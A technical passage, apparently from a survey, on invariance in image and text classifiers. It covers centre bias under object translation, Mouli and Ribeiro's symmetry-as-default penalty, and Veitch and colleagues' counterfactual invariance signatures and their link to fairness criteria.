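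No rotation is involved here, so widening the group to two-dimensional shifts wouldn't help. Theorem 2 doesn't apply either, because it concerns reversible operations on the whole input. Moving an object within a finished picture is not such an operation, since we can't tell from (9, 1, 5, 5) what was behind the 9. A counterfactual input still makes sense, with Z as the object's position in the scene and X(z) as the picture the camera would have taken with the object at z.

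*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an "object transform" from an "image transform", and lists camera angle, occlusion and background among the factors that make the two differ. If a camera looks down at a table from an oblique angle, turning the objects on the table doesn't have the same effect as turning the photograph. Pushing a mug away from the camera moves it up the picture and also makes it look smaller.

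### Tests that move the object

*What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?* moved an object over a plain white background, one pixel at a time, so that every picture had exactly the same pixel content. This tests translation invariance cleanly, but it can't show whether the background matters. The whole-image shifts that Rosenfeld and colleagues used moved the object and background together. When such a shift changed a model's answer, it often did so by changing the model's probabilities a lot, rather than by reversing a near tie.

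To move the object alone, researchers usually cut it out and paste it onto a background. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) did this with 614 objects and 867 backgrounds, varying the objects' location, size and rotation. Networks pretrained on larger datasets were less sensitive to location, and their accuracy improved most for objects in the outer parts of the image. *SI-Score* (2021), which describes the same dataset, explains that backgrounds were removed if they had prominent objects of their own, which a network might have labelled instead.

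Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, studied position and background together. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and filled in the holes. They then pasted each object, at three sizes, into the centre or top right corner of its own background or a random one. The table gives the accuracy of two of the networks tested, for objects that cover a sixteenth or a quarter of the picture.

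| Network and object size | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base, sixteenth | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Base, quarter | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| ResNet-50, sixteenth | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-50, quarter | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |

Moving the object into the corner lowered accuracy in every pair of columns, although the difference was negligible for ResNet-50 with large objects on random backgrounds. Object size had a far larger effect than position, and shrinking a central object from a quarter of the picture to a sixteenth lowered ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy by 47 points on random backgrounds. The test used only one off-centre position, and it pasted whole rectangles, which include a little of the original background.

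Standard data augmentation did not remove the dependence on position. Fatima and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained without augmentation with one trained using a modern recipe, which includes erasing parts of images and mixing images together. The recipe raised accuracy on ordinary test photographs from 76.1% to 80.3%. But for large objects on random backgrounds, the first network scored 46.6% in both the centre and the corner, while the second scored 45.1% in the centre and 36.4% in the corner.

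Accuracy can fall when an object moves for two reasons. The network may respond to position in the frame, because real networks are not exactly translation invariant, or the object's new position may change how much the network relies on the background. The augmented ResNet-50 results give some evidence of the second. When small objects were moved to the corner, the network lost about a fifth of its correct answers on the original backgrounds (49.1% to 38.5%) and about two-thirds on random ones (13.2% to 4.5%). Part of this difference arises because an object's own background helps the network answer correctly wherever the object is. Shifting each whole composite picture by the same distance would separate the two causes better.

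Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, tested more positions. They divided the picture into a three-by-three grid, placed a scaled-down object in each cell in turn, and calculated

centre bias = 1 − (average accuracy in the eight outer cells) / (accuracy in the centre cell).

Centre bias ranged from 17.7% to 24.0% across ten networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, had the highest value, so convolution did not prevent the bias. Accuracy was generally lowest in the four corners.

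Both teams then trained networks on pictures with moved objects. Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of each kind of composite, and the gap between centre and corner almost disappeared. On random backgrounds, for instance, the network scored 54.6% and 54.5% with small objects and 75.3% and 75.5% with large ones. Nauen and colleagues pasted objects at random positions during training, which reduced centre bias for nine of the ten networks, but never below 13.5%. Their training also included original photographs, where objects are mostly central, which may explain why so much bias remained. In both studies the training composites resembled the test composites, so the results show that networks can learn to tolerate moved objects, but not that they would do so equally well in real scenes.

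### The same test with real photographs

Pasted objects lack the shadows and perspective that they would have in a real scene. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) used photographs of objects physically placed on, under or beside a table or chair. They tested 17 models of the CLIP family, which match pictures with captions. Each model had to choose between captions naming the object, the furniture, both (the correct answer), or something else. Objects on the furniture are usually near the centre of the picture, while objects under or beside it usually aren't.

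Every model did worse when the object was off-centre. The smallest drop was from 94.2% to 76.7%, for one of OpenAI's original CLIP models, and the largest was from 89.5% to 33.5%. SigLIP, one of the two best models for central objects at 97.1%, fell to 69.6%.

These photographs are more realistic than composites but less controlled. An object under a table may look smaller or darker than the same object on top of it, and the combination may be less familiar. Chew and colleagues therefore also placed objects of fixed size in the central cell or the outer ring of a grid, over textured backgrounds. Accuracy was again lower off-centre, so differences in size can't explain the whole effect.

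They traced part of the problem to the way many of these models summarise an image. A special unit, the class token, collects information from all the image patches and weights each one differently. In the last layer it gave most weight to patches near the centre, while units for other patches still responded to objects near the edge. Information about those objects was therefore present in the network but didn't reach the final representation. This can't fully explain centre bias in general, because ResNet-50 was also biased even though its final average gives every position equal weight.

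Drawing red boxes around objects found by a separate detector often helped. It raised one model's off-centre accuracy from 35.1% to 69.0% but lowered another's from 31.9% to 21.8%.

The bias doesn't always favour the centre. *CIVET* (2025) placed a single object in each cell of a nine-by-nine grid and asked vision-language models about its properties. On questions about shape, LLaVA-NeXT 13B did worst in the two top corners, at 83% and 90%, and scored 100% in almost every cell of the lower part of the picture. A correction that only redirects attention away from the centre would not address this pattern.

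### How common the two failures are

The rod's failure is probably rare in ordinary image classifiers. A convolutional network with global pooling treats vertical and horizontal shifts alike, and the group of all two-dimensional shifts is normal in the group generated by shifts and rotations. If someone turns a camera on its side, a sideways movement in the scene becomes a vertical one in the picture, but the network is designed to ignore both. The failure occurs only if the designer enforces invariance to just part of the group, or if no convenient normal group exists for the nuisance.

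Rotation can be a nuisance variable. Rotations about the centre of a picture don't form a normal subgroup of the group generated by rotations and shifts, because shifting a picture, rotating it and shifting it back rotates it about a different point. If the label depends on where an object is but not on which way it faces, enforcing invariance to rotations of the whole picture is the wrong remedy.

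Sensitivity to moved objects is much more common. It appeared to some degree in all ten networks tested by Nauen and colleagues and all 17 tested by Chew and colleagues. It does little harm on typical photographs, because people tend to put their subject in the middle. Fatima and colleagues found that objects in ImageNet fill about half of the picture on average and are rarely in the corners. Testing on similar photographs therefore can't show how much a classifier depends on position. That dependence matters more with a fixed camera, which doesn't follow its subject.

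In robotics, moving an object is normally not equivalent to transforming the image. *Symmetric Models for Visual Force Policy Learning* (2023) notes that oblique views and hidden objects often break image symmetry in real problems, particularly for robots, which rarely observe the full state of their surroundings.

Even so, building in an inexact symmetry can help. Wang and colleagues trained networks on pairs of pictures of three coloured ducks. In the second picture, all the ducks had rotated together by a multiple of 45 degrees, and the network had to predict the angle. When the ducks are seen from directly above, rotating them is the same as rotating the picture. The team then altered the pictures to break this equivalence, for instance by using an oblique view. Networks with built-in invariance to rotations of the picture still did better than ordinary convolutional networks of similar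 size, especially with few training examples. In these cases, rotating a picture produced one that would never occur in the data, so the constraint did not force the network to give a wrong answer for any picture that did occur.

In one version of the task, Wang and colleagues reversed the direction of the correct answer whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange duck in the first picture. Rotating the pictures can change which duck is on the left, and so change the correct answer, but an invariant network has to give the same answer for every rotated copy. When the answer is a rotation of 0 or 180 degrees, which is a quarter of the cases, reversing the direction makes no difference, and the network can always be right. For the other six angles, it can be right for at most half of the copies. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. The ordinary network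 had no such limit and did better.

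## Learning invariances that the training data do not show

A designer who builds a symmetry into a network has to know beforehand that it holds, and the training data may not show whether it does. If every training picture is upright, the data contain no information about whether turning a picture on its side changes its label.

More upright pictures wouldn't settle this, just as more unshifted pictures of the rod wouldn't have. Mouli and Ribeiro give the example of a learner that sees the sequence (A, B) with the label C any number of times but never sees (B, A). The probability of (B, A) in the training data is zero, so the probability of each label given (B, A) is undefined, even with infinitely many examples. A network's prediction for (B, A) then depends on its architecture and the details of its training.

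### Symmetry as the default

Mouli and Ribeiro propose assuming that every symmetry on a list holds unless the training data contradict it. For images, the list might contain quarter-turns, vertical flips and reorderings of the colour channels. The network starts with all of these invariances and unlearns the ones that prevent it from fitting the data.

Mouli and Ribeiro justify this by assuming that data collection is economical, meaning that collectors vary what matters to the label and don't spend effort varying what doesn't. Someone collecting pictures of dogs looks for many breeds and settings but has no reason to photograph the dogs upside down. On this assumption, the absence of upside-down dogs is evidence that orientation doesn't affect the label. In the causal model of the rod example, the nuisance variable Z may have a single value throughout the training data, while D, which selects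 the transformations that matter, varies.

Mouli and Ribeiro were partly inspired by psychology, and cite experiments from 1982 in which young children who had learned to respond to D with F also responded to F with D, without having seen an example. Monkeys and baboons did not. The experiments show that people make such inferences, but not that the inferences are usually correct.

### A neuron with two inputs

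The method works by splitting a neuron's weights into parts that respect different symmetries. The simplest case is a neuron that receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which may or may not be interchangeable. The group has two operations, leaving the numbers alone and swapping them. Written as matrices, these are

[1 0; 0 1] and [0 1; 1 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Their average, the Reynolds operator of the group, is [½ ½; ½ ½]. It turns both (3, 7) and (7, 3) into (5, 5).

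Multiplying the weights (1, 1) by this matrix leaves them unchanged, while multiplying (1, −1) gives (0, 0). In general, a neuron without its activation function is invariant to a group exactly when the group's Reynolds operator leaves its weights unchanged. Such weights form the operator's invariant subspace. Every pair of weights is a mixture of the two directions, so we can write the neuron as

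a × (x₁ + x₂) + b × (x₁ − x₂) + c.

The neuron's output depends on the order of its inputs unless b is zero. Training adjusts a, b and c, so the neuron has as many parameters as before.

Training minimises the prediction error plus λ × R, where R penalises less invariant weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. R is 1 if the neuron uses only the (1, 1) direction and 2 if it uses (1, −1), with or without (1, 1).

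Suppose that the training pairs are (1, 2), (4, 5) and (7, 8), and that the labels are their sums, 3, 9 and 15. The formulas x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ + 1 both fit these labels perfectly. For the reversed pair (5, 4), the first formula correctly gives 9 and the second gives 11. The second formula has a = b = c = 1, so its penalty is 2, compared with 1 for the first, and training produces the first formula.

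Now suppose that the label is the first number, and that the data contain both (4, 5) with label 4 and (5, 4) with label 5. A neuron that ignores order must give both pairs the same output, and the best choice is 4.5, with a total squared error of 0.5. Using the (1, −1) direction removes this error but adds a penalty of λ, so the neuron becomes sensitive to order if λ is below 0.5. With 100 copies of each pair, the threshold rises to 50. More data can therefore strengthen an existing contradiction, but they can't create one if the reversed pairs never occur.

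### Ordering the weights by invariance

With several groups of transformations, some weights are invariant to all of them, some to a few and some to none. Mouli and Ribeiro give the example of a filter with 27 weights, covering three by three pixels in three colour channels, where the groups are quarter-turns and reorderings of the channels.

The construction starts with the weights that both Reynolds operators leave unchanged. It then takes the weights invariant to rotation and removes the component that is also invariant to colour, so that the "rotation only" part excludes weights invariant to both. It does the same for colour, and the remaining weights are sensitive to both groups.

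| Part of the filter | Dimensions | Penalty if this is the least invariant part in use |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant to rotation and colour | 3 | 1 |
| Invariant to rotation only | 6 | 2, or 3 if the colour-only part is also in use |
| Invariant to colour only | 6 | 2, or 3 if the rotation-only part is also in use |
| Invariant to neither | 12 | 4 |

To calculate the penalty R, we find the least invariant part in use and count the groups to which it is invariant. R is the number of parts invariant to more groups than this, whether or not they are in use, plus the number of parts in use that are invariant to exactly this many groups. (The printed formula also includes unused parts in the second number, but the paper's explanation and worked example do not.) Training uses a smooth approximation of R because a count can't change gradually.

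Each added group doubles the number of possible combinations, so the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the number of groups. In practice the construction stops once it has found enough directions to cover all the weights, and it took less than a minute in each of Mouli and Ribeiro's experiments.

Stopping early can make the penalty miss some invariances. For a list of five numbers and all ten possible swaps, the construction produces only five directions. Swapping the second and fourth numbers never changes the output with weights (1, 5, 1, 5, 1), but it can with weights (1, 5, 1, 6, 1). Both sets of weights use the same directions and have a penalty of 3, so the penalty doesn't favor the more invariant weights during training.

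To choose λ, Mouli and Ribeiro train with several values, measure accuracy on held-out training data, and pick the largest λ whose accuracy is within 5% of the best. Because the held-out pictures are as upright as the rest, this check can reveal that an invariance lowers accuracy on such pictures, but not that the invariance is correct.

### Twelve tasks

Mouli and Ribeiro tested the method on twelve tasks. Four used handwritten 3s and 4s, four used all ten digits, and four used lists of ten whole numbers. In the image tasks, the network had to identify the digit and whichever of its colour, rotation and flip were relevant. The training images varied only in the relevant respects, while the test images varied in all three.

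In the four number-list tasks, the label was the sum of all ten numbers, the sum of the last nine, the sum of the numbers in even positions minus the sum of those in odd positions, or the count of numbers before the first one below 20. Only the last label depends on the order of the whole list. Its training lists were shuffled, while those for the other three tasks were all sorted.

The table gives accuracy on the test data. The "all forced" networks were invariant to every group on the list, and for number lists the column shows the best of three such networks.

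| Data | Changes that don't affect the label | Standard network | All forced | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s and 4s | None | 96% | 16% | 94% |
| 3s and 4s | Colour | 15% | 50% | 94% |
| 3s and 4s | Rotation and flip | 55% | 32% | 96% |
| 3s and 4s | All three | 50% | 97% | 95% |
| All digits | None | 89% | 16% | 91% |
| All digits | Colour | 5% | 48% | 89% |
| All digits | Rotation and flip | 26% | 44% | 63% |
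| All digits | All three | 11% | 68% | 65% |
| Number lists | None | 100% | 23% | 96% |
| Number lists | Swaps among even or among odd positions | 1% | 1% | 72% |
| Number lists | Swaps among the last nine | 12% | 11% | 42% |
| Number lists | All swaps | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The standard networks did well only when the task needed no unseen invariance. The networks built to be invariant to every symmetry did badly whenever the answer depended on one of those transformations, because their structure prevented their outputs from varying with colour or rotation. The penalised networks performed best on all six tasks that mixed relevant and irrelevant changes, and were close to the better of the other two on the remaining tasks.

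The paper calls the penalised networks' accuracy high in every task, but that overstates scores of 42%, 63% and 65%. Results on the number lists also varied widely between runs, with 95% intervals of 42 ± 19 and 72 ± 27 points. The weaker result was for even and odd positions, where the ideal solution gives equal weight to numbers that aren't next to each other. The penalty can't distinguish some weights, which may have contributed to this result.

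The rule for choosing λ worked well with 3s and 4s. When all three changes were irrelevant, raising λ from 0 to 10 lowered held-out accuracy only from 99.9% to 99.0%, but raised test accuracy from 50% to 95%. The rule worked less well for the sum of the last nine numbers, where it chose λ = 10. With no penalty, average test accuracy was 80%, although results varied so much between runs that the comparison is very uncertain.

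These experiments show that the method can find the right symmetries when the list includes them and the data meet the method's assumptions. The nuisance groups were normal in every task, so ordinary invariance was enough for counterfactual invariance. The experiments can't show how often real datasets meet these conditions.

### Searching for the symmetries to break

*Asymmetry Learning for Counterfactually-Invariant Classification in OOD Tasks* (Mouli and Ribeiro, 2022) turned the default into a search over causal models and replaced the groups with equivalence relations. An equivalence relation sorts inputs into classes whose members count as alike in some respect, and the associated transformations turn an input into another member of its class. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates this with a swinging pendulum whose initial potential energy the classifier should ignore.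 Releasing the pendulum from higher up changes the whole swing, so no simple reordering of the recorded values has the same effect.

Each possible causal model has a different set of transformations that affect the label, so three candidate symmetries allow eight models, from one in which no transformation affects the label to one in which all three do. Asymmetry learning looks for the simplest model that connects the label to the transformations associated with changes in the label. The classifier then breaks the symmetries for those transformations and keeps the others. In the talk *Asymmetry Learning and OOD Robustness*, Ribeiro describes this approach as looking for evidence of asymmetries in the data.

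The search finds classifiers that do equally well on training and test distributions only if certain identifiability conditions hold, which are assumptions under which the data determine the right model. Some such conditions are necessary. Suppose that every rotated picture in a training set is also recoloured and has a different label from the original. The label might depend on rotation, on colour or on both. A preference for simple models rules out "both" but gives no reason to choose rotation over colour.

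The paper uses asymmetry learning to obtain counterfactually invariant representations for two physics tasks. Physics suits the method because known laws often suggest which symmetries to consider, although someone still has to supply the list of symmetries.

### When the default goes wrong

Handwritten digits violate one of the listed symmetries, the half-turn, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. If the two were exact half-turns of each other and each made up a tenth of the data, a network that ignored half-turns would lose 10 percentage points of accuracy. The 5% rule would exclude any λ that caused this loss. But if 9s made up only 3% of the data, a network that called every 9 a 6 would lose 3 points. That network could pass the rule, even though the training set contains clear evidence that half-turns matter for the label.

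The results on all ten digits suggest another problem. When all three changes were irrelevant, the chosen network scored 97.8% on held-out upright digits but 65.0% on transformed ones. An exactly invariant network would have scored about the same on both, so this one must still have been sensitive to some of the transformations. With only 3s and 4s, the scores were 99.0% and 94.9%. The gap is probably wider with ten digits because they all share the same filters. If the network needs filters that respond to half-turns to tell 6 from 9, the penalty doesn't stop it from using them on a 3 or a 4. The default applies to a symmetry as a whole, so it can't easily keep the symmetry for eight digits while breaking it for two.

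A more serious failure occurs when variation is missing by accident. A factory might train a classifier to reject scratched machine parts. The classifier should also reject parts that arrive upside down, but none arrived that way while the engineers were collecting data. Nothing in the training set contradicts invariance to half-turns, so the method imposes it, and the classifier passes upside-down parts that have no scratches. A standard network might pass them too, but its structure would allow it to respond to a part's orientation.

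The engineers could have collected the same training set if orientation didn't matter, so no analysis of those pictures can distinguish the two situations. The engineers have to know why the orientation never varied. Mouli and Ribeiro's theory doesn't cover the accidental case, because it assumes that only the nuisance variable changes between training and test.

The method also gives limited protection against spurious associations. Its causal model assumes that Z can't predict the label in the training data, and the photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand violate this assumption. Suppose a classifier labels 97% of held-out pictures correctly if it uses colour and 90% if it doesn't. Invariance to colour then lowers accuracy by seven points, which under the 5% rule counts as evidence that colour matters, even though the drop comes from ignoring the green of the grass. The method can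 provide invariance to something that never varied in training, but it may reject invariance to a nuisance that varied together with the label.

### Learning the symmetries themselves

More recent work tries to avoid needing a list of symmetries. *Equivariance by Contrast* (2025) learns from pairs of observations, y and gy, where g is an unknown operation from a finite group. It looks for a representation φ in which each operation g acts as multiplication by a matrix R(g), so that φ(gy) = R(g)φ(y). Some earlier methods that used such pairs restricted the kind of matrix, and another had to learn a generative model of the data.

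*Disentangled Representation Learning Through Unsupervised Symmetry Group Discovery* (Dang-Nhu, Annabi and Argentieri, 2026) proposes a method for an embodied agent to discover the symmetry group of its environment on its own. The method aims to learn a representation that keeps the different factors of variation separate. Earlier methods of this kind needed strong prior knowledge of the group's structure or restrictive assumptions about its subgroups.

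This work solves a different problem from Mouli and Ribeiro's. A robot that turns objects over sees them before and after, so it can learn how turning changes their appearance, but a collection of upright photographs contains no such pairs of views. The robot still needs labels or a person's judgement to learn whether rotation matters to a particular task.

Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues test where the training data lack variation by training a classifier to distinguish the original examples from randomly transformed copies. If the classifier can't do better than chance, the dataset probably contains the transformed inputs in similar proportions, and the labels can be used to check whether the transformation matters. If the classifier succeeds, as it easily would with upright photographs, a method that enforces the symmetry is relying on inputs that are rare or absent in the data. The test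 doesn't use the examples' labels, so it can't determine whether the photographers left out a variation because it was irrelevant or because they never encountered it.

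## The case for starting from the causal graph

To build a symmetry into a model, or to learn it from a list, you have to specify the operations that shouldn't matter. Nobody knows how to do this for the mood of a review or the genre of a film. Veitch and colleagues instead name the attribute that shouldn't matter, Z, and draw a causal graph relating it to the input X and the label Y. They need a dataset that records X, Y and either Z or a stand-in for it, such as a star rating for mood.

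This approach suits a different situation from Mouli and Ribeiro's. It cannot help with an attribute that never varied in the training data, but it can be used when Z predicts the label in that data.

### An input in three parts

A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) for all values z and z', except in cases with zero probability. If Z is a reviewer's mood, X(cheerful) and X(gloomy) are the texts the same person would have written about the same pair of shoes in each mood. The definition doesn't require a transformation that turns one text into the other. But the reviewer writes only one of the two texts, so nobody can check the condition directly.

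A causal graph that included every feature of a text, such as its topic, tone and quality of writing, would be too large to use. Veitch and colleagues instead divide the input into three parts, based only on how each part relates to Z and Y. The table gives examples for a causal task, predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful, and an anti-causal task, predicting a reviewer's star rating from the text that explains it.

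| Part of the input | Helpful votes, where Z is mood | Star rating, where Z is film genre |
|---|---|---|
| Z-free part | Mood doesn't affect it (which product the review is about) | Genre doesn't affect it ("a waste of an evening") |
| Y-free part | It doesn't affect the votes (exclamation marks) | The rating doesn't affect it ("haunted house") |
| Shared part | Mood affects it, and it affects the votes (length and detail) | Genre and rating both affect it (the name of an actor who makes good comedies but bad dramas) |

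These parts need not be separate words or pixels. In an example from Fawkes and Evans, one value of Z adds 2 to a number. This changes the number but not whether it is odd or even, so a predictor that uses only whether the number is odd or even is counterfactually invariant. Veitch and colleagues prove that, if Z takes discrete values, one can always define the Z-free part so that a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on that part. They don't have to extract this part from the text, because knowing that it exists is enough to work out how an invariant predictor must behave in ordinary data.

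They call the association between Y and Z purely spurious if, once we know Z and the Z-free part of the input, the rest of the input gives no further information about Y. Assuming this rules out, for example, any effect of review length on votes, because mood influences length. The assumption is strong for real text, and some of the results below depend on it.

### Deriving the independence signatures

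A causal graph shows which variables can be statistically associated, namely those connected by an open path. A path that runs through a common cause or an intermediate step is open until we hold that variable fixed, for instance by looking only at cases where it has one value. A path that runs through a common effect, known as a collider, is closed until we hold that effect fixed. For example, if talent and luck are unrelated but either can win a prize, the less talented prizewinners will tend to be the luckier ones.

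The output of a counterfactually invariant predictor depends only on the Z-free part, so we look for paths between Z and that part to find the predictor's independence signature.

In the anti-causal graph, the label influences the Z-free part of the input, as when a reviewer's rating determines how the reviewer describes the film. Z and Y may be associated through confounding by a common cause U or through selection on a condition S. The paths are

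Z ← U → Y → Z-free part

Z → S ← Y → Z-free part

Z → shared part ← Y → Z-free part.

The paths through U and S are open, the second because S is a common effect that the dataset holds fixed. The path through the shared part is closed because the shared part is also a common effect but is not held fixed. All three paths run through Y, which is never a collider on them, so holding Y fixed closes them all. The signature is therefore that f(X) is independent of Z given Y. Among films that received five stars, for example, the predictions must have the same distribution for comedies as for horror films.

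In the causal graph, the Z-free part influences the label. If the association comes from confounding, the paths are

Z ← U → Y ← Z-free part

Z → shared part → Y ← Z-free part.

Y is now a collider on both paths, so they are closed as long as we don't condition on Y. Counterfactual invariance therefore implies that f(X) is independent of Z, so predicted helpfulness must have the same distribution for cheerful and gloomy reviews. Looking separately at helpful and unhelpful reviews would condition on Y and open the paths, so we shouldn't expect independence within those groups.

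Selection changes the answer. In the causal graph with selection, there is a path

Z → S ← Y ← Z-free part.

This path is open because the dataset contains only selected cases. Y is an intermediate step on it, so holding Y fixed closes it. But holding Y fixed would also open the two paths in the confounded graph, where Y is a collider. So we have to assume that neither path exists, meaning there is no confounding and the association is purely spurious. Then f(X) is independent of Z given Y.

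| Data | Signature of an invariant predictor | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | f(X) independent of Z given Y | Confounding and selection both allowed |
| Causal, confounded | f(X) independent of Z | No selection |
| Causal, selected | f(X) independent of Z given Y | No confounding, purely spurious association |

The theorem gives no signature for causal data with both confounding and selection, because the selection path stays open unless we condition on Y, and conditioning on Y opens the confounding path.

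A predictor that violates the right signature can't be counterfactually invariant, but satisfying that signature doesn't guarantee invariance.

### What the wrong signature does

Suppose that the data are anti-causal, with P(Y=1 | Z=1) = 0.7 and P(Y=1 | Z=0) = 0.3. A predictor uses only the Z-free part of the input and outputs 1 for 90% of the cases where Y is 1 and for 10% of the cases where Y is 0, whatever the value of Z. It is counterfactually invariant and has the right signature. But it outputs 1 more often when Z is 1:

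P(f=1 | Z=1) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

P(f=1 | Z=0) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

This difference is not a fault, because the label is 1 more often when Z is 1. If we replace 0.9 and 0.1 with any two rates a and b, the difference is 0.4 × (a − b). It disappears only if a = b, in which case the predictor carries no information about Y.

Suppose a designer nevertheless requires the two rates to be equal, and the network meets this requirement by outputting 1 for half of each group. It has to change 16 outputs from 1 to 0 in every 100 cases with Z = 1, and 16 from 0 to 1 in every 100 cases with Z = 0. If it can't tell which of its outputs were wrong, its accuracy falls from 90% to about 75%. The wrong requirement also makes an invariant predictor depend on Z, because the network has to detect Z to determine which way to change an output. A case whose Z-free part points to 1 now always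 gets a 1 if Z is 0, but only 76% of the time if Z is 1.

The same conflict arises for any binary label associated with Z. *Legally grounded fairness objectives* (2020) gives a short proof that a predictor can have both kinds of independence only if Z or the predictor is independent of Y. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) shows that there are exceptions with three or more labels. For example, suppose that comedies receive 20% low, 40% medium and 40% high ratings, while horror films receive 40% low, 20% medium and 40% high. A predictor that detects high ratings but can't tell low from medium can have both kinds of independence and still be useful, because the two genres differ only in their proportions of low and medium ratings.

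Applying the conditional signature to causal data with confounding can also do harm. Suppose that half of all reviews are well written, whatever the reviewer's mood, and that readers find the following shares of reviews helpful.

| | Cheerful | Gloomy |
|---|---|---|
| Well written | 80% | 60% |
| Badly written | 40% | 20% |

The differences between cheerful and gloomy reviews come entirely from confounding. A predictor that uses only the quality of the writing is counterfactually invariant to mood, and its output is independent of mood. But among helpful reviews, 67% of the cheerful ones and 75% of the gloomy ones are well written. A designer who required independence given Y would treat this difference as a fault and push the network away from the invariant predictor.

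So the same dataset can call for opposite requirements depending on how it was generated. We have to know whether the text caused the label or the label caused the text, because in general we can't determine this from the recorded values of X, Y and Z.

### Two penalties

Veitch and colleagues turn the signatures into penalties with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Comparing average predictions would not be enough. If a model gives two gloomy reviews probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and gives two cheerful ones 0.5 each, the averages are equal but the predictions clearly depend on mood. MMD looks for the function, within a large family, whose average differs most between the groups. With a common choice of family, there is a shortcut that only requires the similarity of pairs of predictions, exp(−(a − b)² / 2h²), where h sets how quickly similarity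 declines with distance:

MMD² = average similarity within group 0 + average similarity within group 1 − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

With h = 0.3 and each prediction's similarity to itself included, the result for the four reviews is 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35. The result is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

For a binary Y and Z, the penalties are

marginal penalty = MMD between f(X) for Z = 0 and f(X) for Z = 1

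conditional penalty = the same MMD among cases with Y = 0, plus the same MMD among cases with Y = 1.

Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times one of the penalties. The marginal penalty applies to causal data with confounding, and the conditional penalty to anti-causal data or data with selection. The model uses Z only during training and then predicts from X alone.

The method could use any technique that enforces the right independence, not just MMD. For example, an adversarial approach trains a second network to predict Z from the first network's predictions, and trains the first to prevent this.

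### Stress tests on product reviews

Enforcing a signature makes groups of predictions look alike but doesn't guarantee that any single prediction would stay the same if Z changed. Veitch and colleagues therefore tested whether the penalties also helped with individual cases. They used BERT, an early transformer language model, and Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery.

In one experiment, they created a nuisance whose counterfactuals they knew exactly. The label Y was 1 if a review had four or five stars. They drew Z at random for each review, and added the suffix "xxxxx" to every "the" and "and" if Z was 1 and "yyyyy" if Z was 0. They then resampled the reviews so that Y equalled Z in 30% of cases, which left 13,315 for training. The data are anti-causal because reviewers write their text to explain their score, and the association between Y and Z comes from selection. To stress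 test a model, they swapped the suffixes and counted how often the predicted label changed.

With the conditional penalty, which matches the graph, the predicted label changed for as few as 1.4% of reviews. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. Strong marginal penalties made the predictions stable, but accuracy was very low. This agrees with the arithmetic above, since an uninformative predictor satisfies both signatures and its predictions never change.

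Swapping the suffixes is reversible, so a designer who knew about it could have averaged the model's output over the two versions to get exact invariance. The experiment is still useful because it shows that a penalty on groups of predictions can stabilise individual predictions, even when training includes no counterfactual pairs.

In the second experiment, the nuisance was the review's sentiment, which has no known transformation group, and the star rating served as a proxy for it. In the anti-causal task, the model predicted whether the product was tagged "Clothing", and Veitch and colleagues chose a subset of reviews in which the tag was associated with the rating. In the causal task, the model predicted whether readers found the review helpful. The stress test replaced positive adjectives with random negative ones and vice versa, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed.

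On both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal graph reduced sensitivity to the changed adjectives, but on the anti-causal task the marginal penalty increased that sensitivity. This may be because, as in the earlier example, when the label is more common among reviews of one sentiment, a network can equalise its predictions across sentiments only by giving up useful information or by responding to sentiment itself.

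This is good evidence that the choice of penalty matters, although swapping adjectives covers only a small part of what a different mood would change in a review. The causal task was also somewhat artificial, because the team created the association by requiring positive and negative reviews to exceed different vote thresholds to count as helpful. This makes Z a direct cause of the label instead of giving the two a hidden common cause. The marginal signature should still hold, because Y is still a collider between Z and the Z-free part.

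### When the attribute is race or sex

If Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness, which *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) introduced. It requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to a different group. The two signatures also have names in fairness research. Demographic parity means that f(X) is independent of Z, so a lender, for example, approves the same share of applicants from every group. Equalized odds means that f(X) is independent of Z given Y, so the lender's approval rate is the same in every group among applicants who would repay, and also among those who wouldn't.

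Veitch and colleagues point out that, under their theorem, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in causal data with confounding and equalized odds in the other cases they cover. So both criteria can follow from a single idea of fairness, applied to data that arose in different ways, though people often present them as rival ideas that society must choose between. Veitch and colleagues leave open the ethical question of whether counterfactual fairness should have this fundamental role.

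In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) extended the correspondence to a third criterion, calibration, which requires that among people who receive the same prediction, the rate of positive outcomes is the same in every group. They matched each criterion to a way data can become biased.

Demographic parity corresponds to measurement error. For example, a court wants to predict who will commit another crime, but its records show only crimes that the authorities reported and prosecuted. In this example, race affects whether a crime gets into the records but not whether someone commits one. Equalized odds corresponds to selection that depends on the label, as when people with a disease and people with more money are both more likely to have the lab tests that put them in the dataset. Calibration corresponds to selection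 that depends on the inputs, as when a bank has data only on people whose finances and background led them to become customers.

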